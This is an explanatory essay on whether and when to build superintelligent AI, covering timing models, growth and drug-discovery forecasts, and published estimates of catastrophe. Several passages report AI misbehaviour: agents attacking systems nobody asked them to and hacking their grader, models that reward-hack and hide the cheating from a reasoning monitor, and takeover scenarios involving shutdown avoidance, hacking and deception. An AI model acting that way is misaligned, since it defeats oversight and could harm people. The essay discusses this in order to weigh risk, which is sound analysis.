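# Superintelligent AI: whether its disruption could outweigh its benefits, and whether to delay it

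## The two questions: whether to build it, and when

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but many leading AI companies say they aim to, and people who study it disagree about what those companies should do. Some argue that building it too fast is reckless, because humans could permanently lose control of it or go extinct. Others argue that not building it would let people die whom it could have saved, since it might find cures for most diseases and for ageing. Many people accept both points, including the head of the AI company Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026).

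The dispute conflates whether to ever build superintelligence with when to launch it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom models the two questions separately. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he likens humanity to a heart patient considering risky surgery. The patient has to decide whether to have the operation at all, and whether to have it now or wait for a better surgeon while the disease gets worse.

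Whether to build superintelligence depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe is and how valuable a good outcome would be. Let p be the probability that launching superintelligence ends in human extinction or permanent loss of control, and count either result as worth nothing. Building is then better than never building if (1 − p) times the value of a good outcome exceeds the value of life without superintelligence. If a good outcome is worth twice as much as life without superintelligence, building is better as long as p is below 50 percent. If it is worth ten times as much, the limit is 90 percent. People who expect superintelligence to cure ageing can therefore accept a risk that others consider far too high.

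Whether to build superintelligence is a separate question from when to build it. Someone who would accept a 20 percent risk rather than give up superintelligence forever may still refuse to build it this year if five more years of research would reduce the risk to 5 percent. But waiting also does harm, because people keep dying in the meantime and gains in health and income arrive later, too late for some.

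Most of the current disagreement is about when to build superintelligence. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for a global ban of unlimited duration, seem on Bostrom's reading to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States and China to agree on a temporary pause, told Semafor in July 2026 that his group are "not exactly de-growthers" and that anyone who wants the abundance has to avoid the risks first. For some people, though, a long delay would amount to a permanent ban, since someone who is eighty now would almost certainly die before a forty-year wait ended.

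### The vocabulary of the debate

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across virtually all cognitive work. It could do the desk work of a competent accountant or biologist, whereas a superintelligence would outperform the best people in every profession. Writers do not always distinguish the two. Bostrom deliberately leaves the boundary between them unspecified because his argument does not depend on it.

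Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Alignment can fail without malice or even great ability on the system's part. In the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident of 2026, as Amodei recounts it, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader evaluating their performance. The damage was small, but the worry is that a far more capable system could behave the same way.

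Proposals for delay come in three strengths, all concerning frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, including unreleased ones. A pause is a temporary stop to improving or deploying such models. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, includes one version among its proposals: the government would make companies use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models, leaving none to train new ones.

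Pacing slows capability gains without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. The same proposals include a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research, which would hold back the process by which each generation of AI speeds up the making of the next. The word caught on after more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. As Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they wanted the US government to help build the tools for one, in case it becomes necessary. (Usage varies here as well: the AI Futures Project counts a full pause as one form of pacing, while Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training.)

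A ban is an open-ended prohibition on building superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which tens of thousands of people have signed since October 2025, calls for one. The organisers' announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, gives two conditions for lifting it: broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The ban is therefore formally a position on when to build superintelligence, but it would amount to a decision never to build it if scientists never reached that consensus.

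### Danger per month and danger per step

Comparing launch dates requires a way to add up danger over time. The usual tool is the hazard rate, the chance per month or year of a disaster, given that none has happened yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), gives an example with a hazard of 1 percent a month. Over twelve months the cumulative hazard is 0.12, so the chance of disaster within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because a disaster in March rules out a first disaster in April. Multiplying twelve monthly survival chances of 99 percent gives the matching chance of avoiding disaster, about 89 percent.

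A small monthly risk can become large over a year. The AI Futures Project's proposals include, as an example, a legal cap of 1 percent existential risk per company per month. If three companies were at the cap and their risks were simply added together, the total would be 3 percent a month, or about 30 percent over a year.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* separates state risk from step risk. State risk accumulates with time spent in a situation. The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids as an example. An asteroid is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is another year in which it could. Step risk comes from moving to a new capability level, however long the move takes. The standard example is switching on the first superintelligence. Gan compares the two risks to mountaineering, where each day spent high up carries some danger and each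 stretch of climbing adds some more.

AI development involves both. A model already in use can act against its developers' intentions on any day it runs, so it adds state risk. Training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, adds step risk. Gan writes the cumulative hazard H of a whole period of development as

H = ∫ h(F) · t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

where F is the capability of the best model, h(F) the hazard per month of operating a model of that capability, t′(F) the number of months spent per unit of capability gained, and k(F) the hazard of each unit gained. Time appears only in the first integral. Halve the speed of development and the months at each level double, so the state risk doubles too. The second integral stays where it was, because developers still have to climb the same distance. On this accounting, slowing down and doing nothing else makes the world less safe.

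Safety research can reverse the result, as an invented example shows. Suppose the current model carries a state hazard of 0.5 percent a month, and the step to the next model carries a step hazard of 0.30. Taking the step today means a 26 percent chance of disaster. Waiting a year with no safety research adds 0.06 of state hazard and raises the chance to 30 percent. But suppose researchers use the year, and each month of their work removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, a rate that Gan uses. The step hazard then falls to about 0.11, the state hazard over the year comes to about 0.04, and the chance of disaster falls to 13 percent. In this example, waiting lowers the chance of disaster as long as research removes more than about 1.7 percent of the later hazard each month. That threshold is the monthly state hazard divided by the step hazard.

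*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses similar accounting to argue for speed. It shows that if the danger at each moment depends only on the level of technology, and the dangerous period eventually ends, then faster progress lowers total risk because humanity spends less time in that period. In its model, a society that stops at a level with any hazard at all will eventually meet disaster. But the result requires all technologies to speed up together, including protective ones. The paper also gives a counterexample in which protective policies and tools improve over time at a rate that doesn't depend on the pace of other progress. In that case, a large enough acceleration reduces the chance of long-run survival from a positive value to zero. Much of the case for delaying AI rests on the belief that the world resembles this counterexample, in that safety work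 needs time and would not go faster merely because capabilities did.

The claim that step risk does not depend on speed is also an assumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that it holds if each risky experiment is equally dangerous no matter how many others are running at the same time. If taking several steps in one month makes each harder to monitor, slowing down helps a little even before any research results arrive.

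### Four quantities

The answers to both questions depend on four quantities. One is the size and speed of the benefits. Size matters most for whether to build superintelligent AI, as the arithmetic with p showed. Speed matters because a cure helps only those still alive when it reaches them, and even a well-designed drug may have to be tested and manufactured first. Another quantity is the risk at launch, which is the value of p when somebody switches the system on.

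The third is how fast that risk falls with waiting, and estimates differ widely. Disagreement about this rate alone can lead one person to support a two-year pause and another to oppose any pause. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligence built that year would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. That removes a fiftieth of the initial risk per year, while Gan's rate of 8.3 percent a month removes nearly two thirds of it. McAleese was writing when researchers had only weak models to study, whereas Gan models the period after AI has fully automated software engineering. McAleese calls the guess very uncertain. Gan chose the rate so that the model would reproduce the AI Futures Project's own judgments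 about risk, and notes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard.

The last factor is the harm from each year of waiting. This includes that year's deaths and lost gains, as well as the state risk that builds up in the meantime. That risk comes both from AI models already in use and from background risk, which is the death and disaster people face if superintelligence is not built.

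### Whose interests count

The size of that loss depends on a moral choice. The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now, while the impersonal view also counts the interests of everyone who might exist later, including those who will never be born if humanity dies out.

Suppose a launch today carries a 20 percent risk and would save everyone then living if it went well. On the person-affecting view, each person has an 80 percent chance of reaching the good outcome. At the rate of 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom uses, about 62 million people, or roughly three quarters of 1 percent of the world's population, die during a year's delay. If the year's research cuts the risk to 18 percent, the average person's chance rises to 81.4 percent and the delay is worth it. If it cuts the risk only to 19.5 percent, the chance falls to 79.9 percent and launching at once is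 better.

The same year of delay is much easier to justify on the impersonal view. Ordinary deaths are still a loss, but they do not end humanity, and the number of people who might live in the future could far exceed the number alive today. The main danger of delay is therefore that some other disaster could wipe out humanity in the meantime. McAleese puts the risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 0.0001 percent a year. A fall in AI risk from 20 to 19.5 percent is thousands of times larger, so the delay is clearly worthwhile on this view, though it was not on the person-affecting view. Including the risks of nuclear war and engineered pathogens narrows the gap.

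The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 27*, on a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, says that the person-affecting view usually favours haste, because people alive today will otherwise die within a century or so. But it adds that if some technology has a fair chance of greatly extending those people's lives, they have far more to lose from a catastrophe, so a purely self-interested person should be more careful about trading safety for speed.

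## What a delay would cost in lives and growth

Most of the case for launching superintelligence soon is medical. Bostrom expects it to find cures for all diseases and therapies that restore old people to youthful health, for instance by regrowing neurons lost to Alzheimer's. Amodei believes, more modestly, that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

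Curing diseases would add far fewer years of life than slowing ageing. An eighty-five-year-old who recovers from cancer will probably die of something else soon, whereas a treatment for ageing could add decades. Bostrom assumes such a treatment in his calculations, with a resulting life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

Several heads of drug companies reject Amodei's timetable. In Mint's *Silicon Valley promises AI will cure disease. Drugmaker CEOs aren't buying It*, Jeff Leiden of Vertex Pharmaceuticals recalls a technology executive telling him that AI would cure 90 percent of human disease within seven years, which Leiden calls "complete BS". Vertex had about 50 AI companies search its data on 10,000 compounds, and none produced a working drug. This is good evidence about the tools those companies had, but weak evidence about superintelligence, which by definition would be far better at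 biology than Vertex's own scientists. Some executives add that biology is too complicated even for superintelligence, but that claim and Amodei's timetable are both predictions.

Bostrom also expects superintelligence to protect humanity from other dangers by helping governments avoid wars and by countering engineered pathogens. This benefit is hard to estimate because it depends on how large those dangers are, and some of them come from AI itself. Some defences can also start before superintelligence arrives. The think tank IFP wants US agencies to invest in biosecurity and cybersecurity now.

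### How much faster the economy might grow

The US economy grows by about 2 percent a year. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, collect much higher predictions from people close to the AI industry. Amodei has said 10 to 15 percent, and Leopold Aschenbrenner 30 percent or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, expects the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s. Over fifteen years, growth of 4.7 percent a year doubles income, and growth of 16.6 percent a year multiplies it by ten.

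Standard growth theory allows such rates. The supply of workers normally limits growth, because an economy cannot quickly increase it. If machines can do the work, companies can use the proceeds to build more machines, and the supply of workers no longer limits growth. In a simulation by the research group Epoch AI, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of economically useful tasks.

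The main objection is that the tasks left to humans will hold back everything else. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call them weak links. In a simple version of their model, total output Y depends on the output Y_i of every task:

Y = (Σ Y_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1

Here σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another, and a value below 1 means that tasks are poor substitutes. If σ is 0.5, the formula becomes Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …). Suppose there are ten tasks, each done by one worker with an output of 1, so that Y is 0.1. If machines can then do three of the tasks in unlimited amounts, three of the fractions fall to zero and Y rises to 1/7, a gain of only 43 percent. If the three displaced workers help with the other seven tasks, output reaches about twice its original level and stays there until machines take over another task.

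Fast growth is still possible for a while. Output grows 19 percent a year if it doubles over four years, but only 2.3 percent a year if it doubles over thirty. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how quickly automation spreads, and the economist Charles Jones has published very different results depending on that speed. In his paper with Tonetti, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

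*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) considers three paths up to 2030 but does not give their probabilities. US growth in 2030 is 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 percent, depending on the path, according to Qazinform's *AI could boost U.S. GDP by up to 32% by 2030*. The highest figure requires AI to perform almost half of today's cognitive work by then.

The lowest estimates come from adding up time saved on existing tasks. The method multiplies the share of tasks that AI can help with, the share of those where using it is profitable, labour's share of costs, and the saving per task. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 papers that put different inputs into this formula. With Daron Acemoglu's inputs, the formula gives less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, compared with 0.7 using those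 of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) applies Acemoglu's framework to new experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, and estimates a productivity gain of about 20 percent over a decade. That is more than twenty times Acemoglu's figure, even though it leaves out any speeding up of research.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports forecasts from 69 economists, collected between October 2025 and February 2026. Their median forecast for US growth in 2050 was 2.5 percent. They gave a 14 percent chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. If that happened, they expected growth of 3.5 percent in 2050, with an 80 percent range from 1 to 7 percent. AI experts in the same survey expected 5.3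 percent in that scenario, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

The 14 percent figure may be out of date, since Amodei dates a sharp acceleration of AI progress to the summer of 2026. The 3.5 percent figure is harder to dismiss, because it already assumes rapid progress. Moll and Imas also accept that capabilities are exploding, yet they think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years and consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. They argue that double-digit growth would require several things, including rapid automation across the whole economy and enough demand for the extra output. Their view seems better supported for the next decade or so, though neither the survey nor their essay is mainly about superintelligence.

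### What has reached patients

AI has sped up the search for drugs. Researchers start with a target, usually a protein involved in the disease, and look for a molecule that acts on it. The AI drug company Insilico Medicine reports getting from target to finished drug candidate in about eighteen months. The same work used to take four to six years, according to Santoro (2026) in ProMarket. Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026) gives a similar example from Novo Nordisk, which has cut its rounds of designing and testing a molecule from about eight to three and the length of each round from eight weeks to four, reducing the total from about 64 weeks to 12.

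The number of AI-enabled drugs reaching clinical trials and the market has grown slowly. In March 2026 researchers counted 129 candidates in trials, only about a dozen more than eight months earlier. Whether any such drug has reached the market depends on the definition of an AI-discovered drug, and there is no agreed standard. In September the US drug regulator, the FDA (2026), approved lirafugratinib for a form of bile duct cancer. Relay Therapeutics discovered the molecule with a platform that combines computation and laboratory experiments, according to Heffernan's *AI is finding drugs faster*. But AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) still lists no approved AI-discovered drug.

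Other medical uses are further along. DeepTech's *AI治病，走到哪一步了？* (2026) cites a count of 950 AI medical devices with FDA authorisation, 723 of them in radiology. It also describes a personalised cancer vaccine from Moderna and Merck that met its main goal in a late-stage melanoma trial in August 2026. Machine learning is one step in the vaccine's design.

Between 80 and 90 percent of AI-discovered drugs pass the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety, compared with a historical norm of about half. About 40 percent pass the second phase, which tests whether a drug helps patients, no better than other drugs. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that AI is good at making well-behaved molecules but does not yet improve the choice of target. The samples are small, but Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*,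 describes the same pattern among small biotechnology companies. The chemist Michael Levitt's explanation, in City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026), is that scientists have good computer models of proteins, but "we don't have good computer models for patients".

A mathematical proof is finished once somebody has checked it, without the years of trials that a newly designed molecule needs. Moll and Imas link to OpenAI's announcement of a solution to a problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, as a sign that the capabilities explosion is already happening. But a proof adds almost nothing to measured output until somebody finds a use for it.

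### Why the gains would arrive late

AI found the target and designed the molecule for rentosertib, Insilico's drug for a disease that scars the lungs, but testing the drug still takes years. Its final phase of trials began in September 2026 and should run until the end of 2029. In this phase, 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites receive the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The lead investigator, quoted by Insilico Medicine (2026), says approval will take three to four years from the start of the phase, even under favourable conditions. For drugs in general, *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives a median clinical development time of 8.3 years and an approval rate of 7.9 percent for candidates entering trials.

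A superintelligence that understood disease well enough to choose the right targets could raise that share a great deal. It could also shorten some trials. Sanofi has already used an AI-enabled approach to skip a dose-selection study for an asthma drug, which saved at least a year. Part of the time is also organisational. Roland attributes the slower drug development of 2025 to longer trials, caused in large part by patient enrolment, and to longer gaps between trials. But a trial that requires 52 weeks of observation will still take at least that long, however intelligent the AI, unless regulators accept a shorter period.

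This problem is worst for treatments for ageing, because a trial that measures how long people live takes many years. Regulators could instead accept a substitute measure. Insilico reports that rentosertib lowered patients' readings on six "ageing clocks", which estimate the body's biological age. Relying on these clocks would make trials faster but less conclusive, because it is still uncertain whether a lower reading means a longer life.

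Approved treatments also have to reach people. Children still die of malaria, which doctors can already cure. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of AGI would reduce deaths quickly, because trials and global scale-up take time. But his basic timing model assumes that mortality falls as soon as a superintelligence launch succeeds.

The wider economy also takes time to benefit from new technology. Some economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey pointed out that electrification and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build.

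### Gains that do not need superintelligence

A pause on new capabilities would leave existing models running. Drug companies could keep designing molecules with them, hospitals could buy more of the software that reads scans, and the 129 drug candidates already in trials could stay there. The pause would postpone anything that needs a better model than the best one available when the pause starts, including superintelligence and every improvement on the way to it.

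A pause could speed up the spread of existing models. IFP proposes that if automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, the government should encourage companies to move computing power and staff from that research to safety work, serving customers and building new applications, such as successors to the protein-structure model AlphaFold. IFP sees "huge value" in spreading existing capabilities. It opposes a ban on new data centres, which would deprive society of gains from both future and existing models, since existing models need computing power too.

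Experiments on office work give a rough measure of the productivity gains a pause would forgo. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, each year of frontier model progress cut the time tasks took by 8 percent. After a one-year pause, a task would take about 9 percent longer than it would have with the newer model. Workers would keep the gains from earlier models, and companies that had not yet adopted AI could still do so.

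Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing undesirable partly because of AI's benefits. This reason applies only to the benefits that need better models. Nobody has measured what share of the total those are, and the share changes over time. If existing models and ordinary research find many cures on their own, superintelligence will have fewer deaths left to prevent, and delaying it will do less harm.

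### Putting numbers on a year's delay

About 62 million people die each year. Delaying superintelligence by a year would add only the deaths that it would have prevented and nothing else would have. That is 6.2 million deaths if the share is 10 percent, and about 56 million if it is 90 percent. Preventing 90 percent would almost certainly require a treatment for ageing.

A rollout lag does not by itself reduce the number of deaths a delay would cause. Suppose superintelligence launches in 2035 and its treatments reach patients ten years later, in 2045. If it launches in 2036 instead, they arrive in 2046. The people whom the treatments would have saved in 2045 then die because of the delay, although nobody dies because of it in 2035.

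The lag matters because medicine does not stand still in the meantime. Suppose, as an invented figure, that other progress, including cures found with existing AI models, removes 5 percent a year of the deaths that only superintelligence could otherwise have prevented. A year's delay then costs the following number of lives, in millions:

| Share of deaths preventable at launch | No lag | 5-year lag | 15-year lag |
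|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 6.2 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| 50 percent | 31 | 24 | 14 |
| 90 percent | 56 | 43 | 26 |

A lag of zero is implausible given the record of drug trials, and fifteen years may be too pessimistic if superintelligence can help redesign the trials. With a five-year lag, estimates of the lives lost to a delay still range from about 5 million to 43 million, almost entirely because the share of deaths that could be prevented is uncertain.

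Two adjustments lower these figures. Superintelligence saves lives only if the launch goes well, so a 20 percent probability of catastrophe reduces the 24 million lives to about 19 million. The delay can also shorten the time between launch and treatments reaching people. If governments and companies use the year to recruit trial patients faster and expand drug factories, and treatments therefore arrive six months sooner after launch, the year's delay postpones them by only six months and half as many lives are lost. Only work that would not have happened without the delay counts toward this reduction.

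The table also counts all deaths equally. Preventing a death may give someone with several diseases two more years, or many decades if doctors can treat ageing. The number of deaths is therefore a poor measure of the years of life lost.

The same approach works for growth. Suppose the economy grows by 2 percent a year before launch and faster afterwards. A year's delay then lowers output at every later date by one year's extra growth, for as long as the faster growth lasts. At the three growth rates from Korinek and colleagues, output would be 0.4, 3.2 or 11.6 percent lower. People who live through the delay reach any given income a year later. These percentages are too high for a pause on new capabilities, because some of the growth in all three scenarios would come from companies adopting existing models.

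## How likely a catastrophe is, and what the estimates rest on

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates of the chance of catastrophe that range from less than 0.01 percent to 99.9 percent. A figure of 20 percent is convenient for worked examples. Nobody has launched a superintelligence, so there is no record of how often a launch goes wrong. The estimates are instead judgments based on an argument about how humans could lose control and on the behaviour of much weaker models.

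### How humans could lose control

Developers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing its goals into it. They cannot simply read those numbers to find out what goals it has learned. The model may score well because it does what people want, or because it has learned what the grader rewards. Paul Christiano, who co-invented a training method behind ChatGPT, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them.

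An AI with unintended goals can do little harm unless it is also capable. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, names four skills that would make such goals deadly: hacking, persuading people, concealing thoughts from them, and coordinating many agents. Companies already train AI in closely related skills. A system would not need to beat humans at everything to be dangerous. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, says that an AI that surpassed enough human abilities would be very useful or very dangerous.

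Such a system could come into conflict with people without hating them. More computers, energy and money would help it achieve almost any goal, as would avoiding being switched off. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Bostrom's version of this point, that humans consist of useful resources and depend on many more. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that very smart systems with strange drives would rearrange the world for their own purposes, and that "we die as a side effect".

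Training a model not to show a fault can teach it to hide the fault, which makes it harder for developers to notice and fix. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which a monitor could detect cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and trained hard enough, the model kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it. Irving, in an interview with Reed (2026), says developers can try again if an experiment produces a weak model, but may not get the chance if it produces a capable model with the wrong goals.

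Control could also slip away without any single system seizing it, as companies and governments each hand more decisions to AI.

For a takeover to happen, the system's goals must differ from the intended ones, it must be able to act on them, and people must fail to correct it in time. Someone who gives each of these an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it have happened, arrives at 51 percent overall, while someone who gives each a 30 percent chance arrives at under 3 percent. Moderate disagreements about each step therefore produce a very large disagreement about the result.

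### Why self-improvement leaves less time

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's model, wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. On a fixed test of making AI training code run faster, Claude's average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speedup. Anthropic does not expect these gains to carry over fully to real training, and humans still chose most of the research questions.

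The length of the tasks that models can complete now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months before. If safety researchers need a year to understand a fault and design a remedy, task length would grow eightfold in that time, compared with 3.3-fold at the old pace. The remedy would then be designed for models much weaker than those in use.

AI models could also pass their faults on to the successors they build. Anthropic warns that today's rare cases of misalignment could become more frequent and harder to understand in this way, until people lose control. It also describes a good outcome, in which well-aligned models solve alignment problems that humans could not, or stop development themselves. Progress might instead stall for lack of chips, electricity or new ideas, though Anthropic thinks this is unlikely.

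Human review already slows AI development because Claude writes code faster than people can check it. Anthropic has added an automated Claude reviewer to read proposed changes. If companies rely on such reviewers alone, they will develop AI faster but lose the chance for a person to notice mistakes.

### What the sceptics dispute

Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports the most dismissive view held by a prominent researcher. LeCun won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for helping to develop the methods behind modern AI. According to *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, he argues that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, and that language models are a dead end. The point about evolution is a good reply to anyone who assumes that intelligent machines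 must want power, but it does not answer Bostrom's argument, which requires only that a system find resources useful. The claim about language models has become harder to defend since AI began solving famous problems in mathematics, and even if it is right, it would mean only that superintelligence will come from a different kind of AI.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object on different grounds. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning one as transformative as the industrial revolution but also as gradual. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan expects adaptation to AI to take decades, as it did with electricity. He gives no probability of catastrophe. He says the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks it, a possibility he takes seriously without "losing sleep over it". Slow adoption limits the harm from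 AI that people choose to deploy, but it offers less protection against a system that breaks into computers, because such a system can spread without being adopted.

A professor writing in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* makes a similar point about power, arguing that a superintelligence that wanted to cover the planet in paperclip factories would need planning permission and that protesters and courts would get in its way. This argument is convincing for an AI that pursues its goals openly and legally, but less convincing for one that can hack, deceive and recruit human helpers.

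### Takeover without extinction

Christiano defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now. In that situation, a president who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks many people would quite likely die during a takeover or soon after. In Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he says that "most people could die", but neither statement means that everyone would.

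Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* argues that killing every human would be hard even for a hostile AI. People live on every continent and on remote islands that a pandemic might never reach. An AI might also have reasons to spare them. At first it would need people to run power stations and chip factories. Once robots could do that work, the AI would give up little by leaving humanity a small part of the planet, so even a slight concern for human life might be enough. The counterargument is that a completely indifferent system would have no reason to give up even that much. An AI could also kill people unintentionally by altering the climate or using up farmland.

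How much the distinction matters depends on what life after a takeover would be worth. If a good outcome is worth twice as much as life without superintelligence, and every catastrophe has zero value, the highest acceptable risk is 50 percent. If half of all catastrophes instead leave everyone alive, with lives half as good as they would have been without superintelligence, the limit rises to 57 percent. The limit stays at 50 percent for someone who thinks permanent subjection is as bad as death.

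### The published estimates

The best-known survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023. All had published in leading AI venues. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the version of the question. On one version, the mean was 16.2 percent and the median 5 because a minority gave very high answers.

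The survey predates most of the recent progress. Claude could do software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024 and of twelve hours two years later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports experts' forecasts from May and June 2026 of the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, their median estimate is 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, the figures are 5 and 10 percent. In that scenario, they put the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause, including AI, at 15 percent by 2100.

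Several well-known researchers give higher numbers. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted his in September 2026 after a colleague resigned in protest. TechSpot (2026) adds that he considers the risk from current models low and worries about self-improvement leading to superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work underlying modern AI, has put the risk at 10 to 20 percent, and Joop's *Als AI één kans op vijf heeft om ons te vernietigen* gives the timeframe as within thirty years. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that he also called a 10 percent chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". Yudkowsky and Soares think that continuing on the present path will almost certainly end the human species, according to the summary of their book in the Centre for Media,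 Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei and Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, neither of whom was speaking specifically of extinction.

| Who, and when | Event | Time horizon | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 (median) | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None given | 5 percent |
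| The same survey (median) | The same, because humans cannot control AI | None given | 10 percent |
| Forecasting panel's experts, mid-2026 (median) | AI kills over a tenth of humanity, if progress is rapid | By 2050 | 5 percent |
| Hinton, before September 2026 | AI ends humanity | Thirty years | 10 to 20 percent |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10 percent |
| Bengio, 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None given | 20 percent |
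| Amodei, by 2025 | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | None given | 10 to 25 percent |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover, if developers go as fast as they can | None given | About 50 percent |
| Irving, October 2026 | Everyone dies | Depends on actions over the next two to ten years | About 50 percent |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Everyone dies, if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods | None given | Near certainty |
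| LeCun, by 2025 | "Doom", without a single definition | None given | Below 0.01 percent |

### Why the figures differ

The estimates differ partly because they cover different events. A takeover that kills nobody counts for Christiano but not for Hubinger. Hubinger's event requires an AI to kill all humans, while the forecasting panel's requires only that more than a tenth die. His horizon is also shorter. Both differences should make his figure lower than the panel's, but it is at least twice the panel's estimate for 2050, even in the panel's rapid scenario, so he and the typical expert on the panel disagree about the risk as well as defining it differently.

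Estimates are also hard to compare when they cover different periods. If the danger were the same every year, a 10 percent risk over ten years would become 27 percent over thirty, and Hinton's 10 to 20 percent over thirty years would be about 3 to 7 percent over ten. His estimate could still fit a 10 percent risk over the next decade if he thinks most of the danger comes early, around the time somebody first builds a superintelligence.

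Many estimates also include the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence, but the decision to launch one depends on the risk if somebody does. Suppose a researcher gives a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within ten years, all of it from superintelligence, and a 50 percent chance that anyone launches a superintelligence in that time. The researcher's probability of catastrophe if someone launches one is then 20 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of catastrophe if somebody builds superintelligence, which is one reason their number looks so extreme beside the others.

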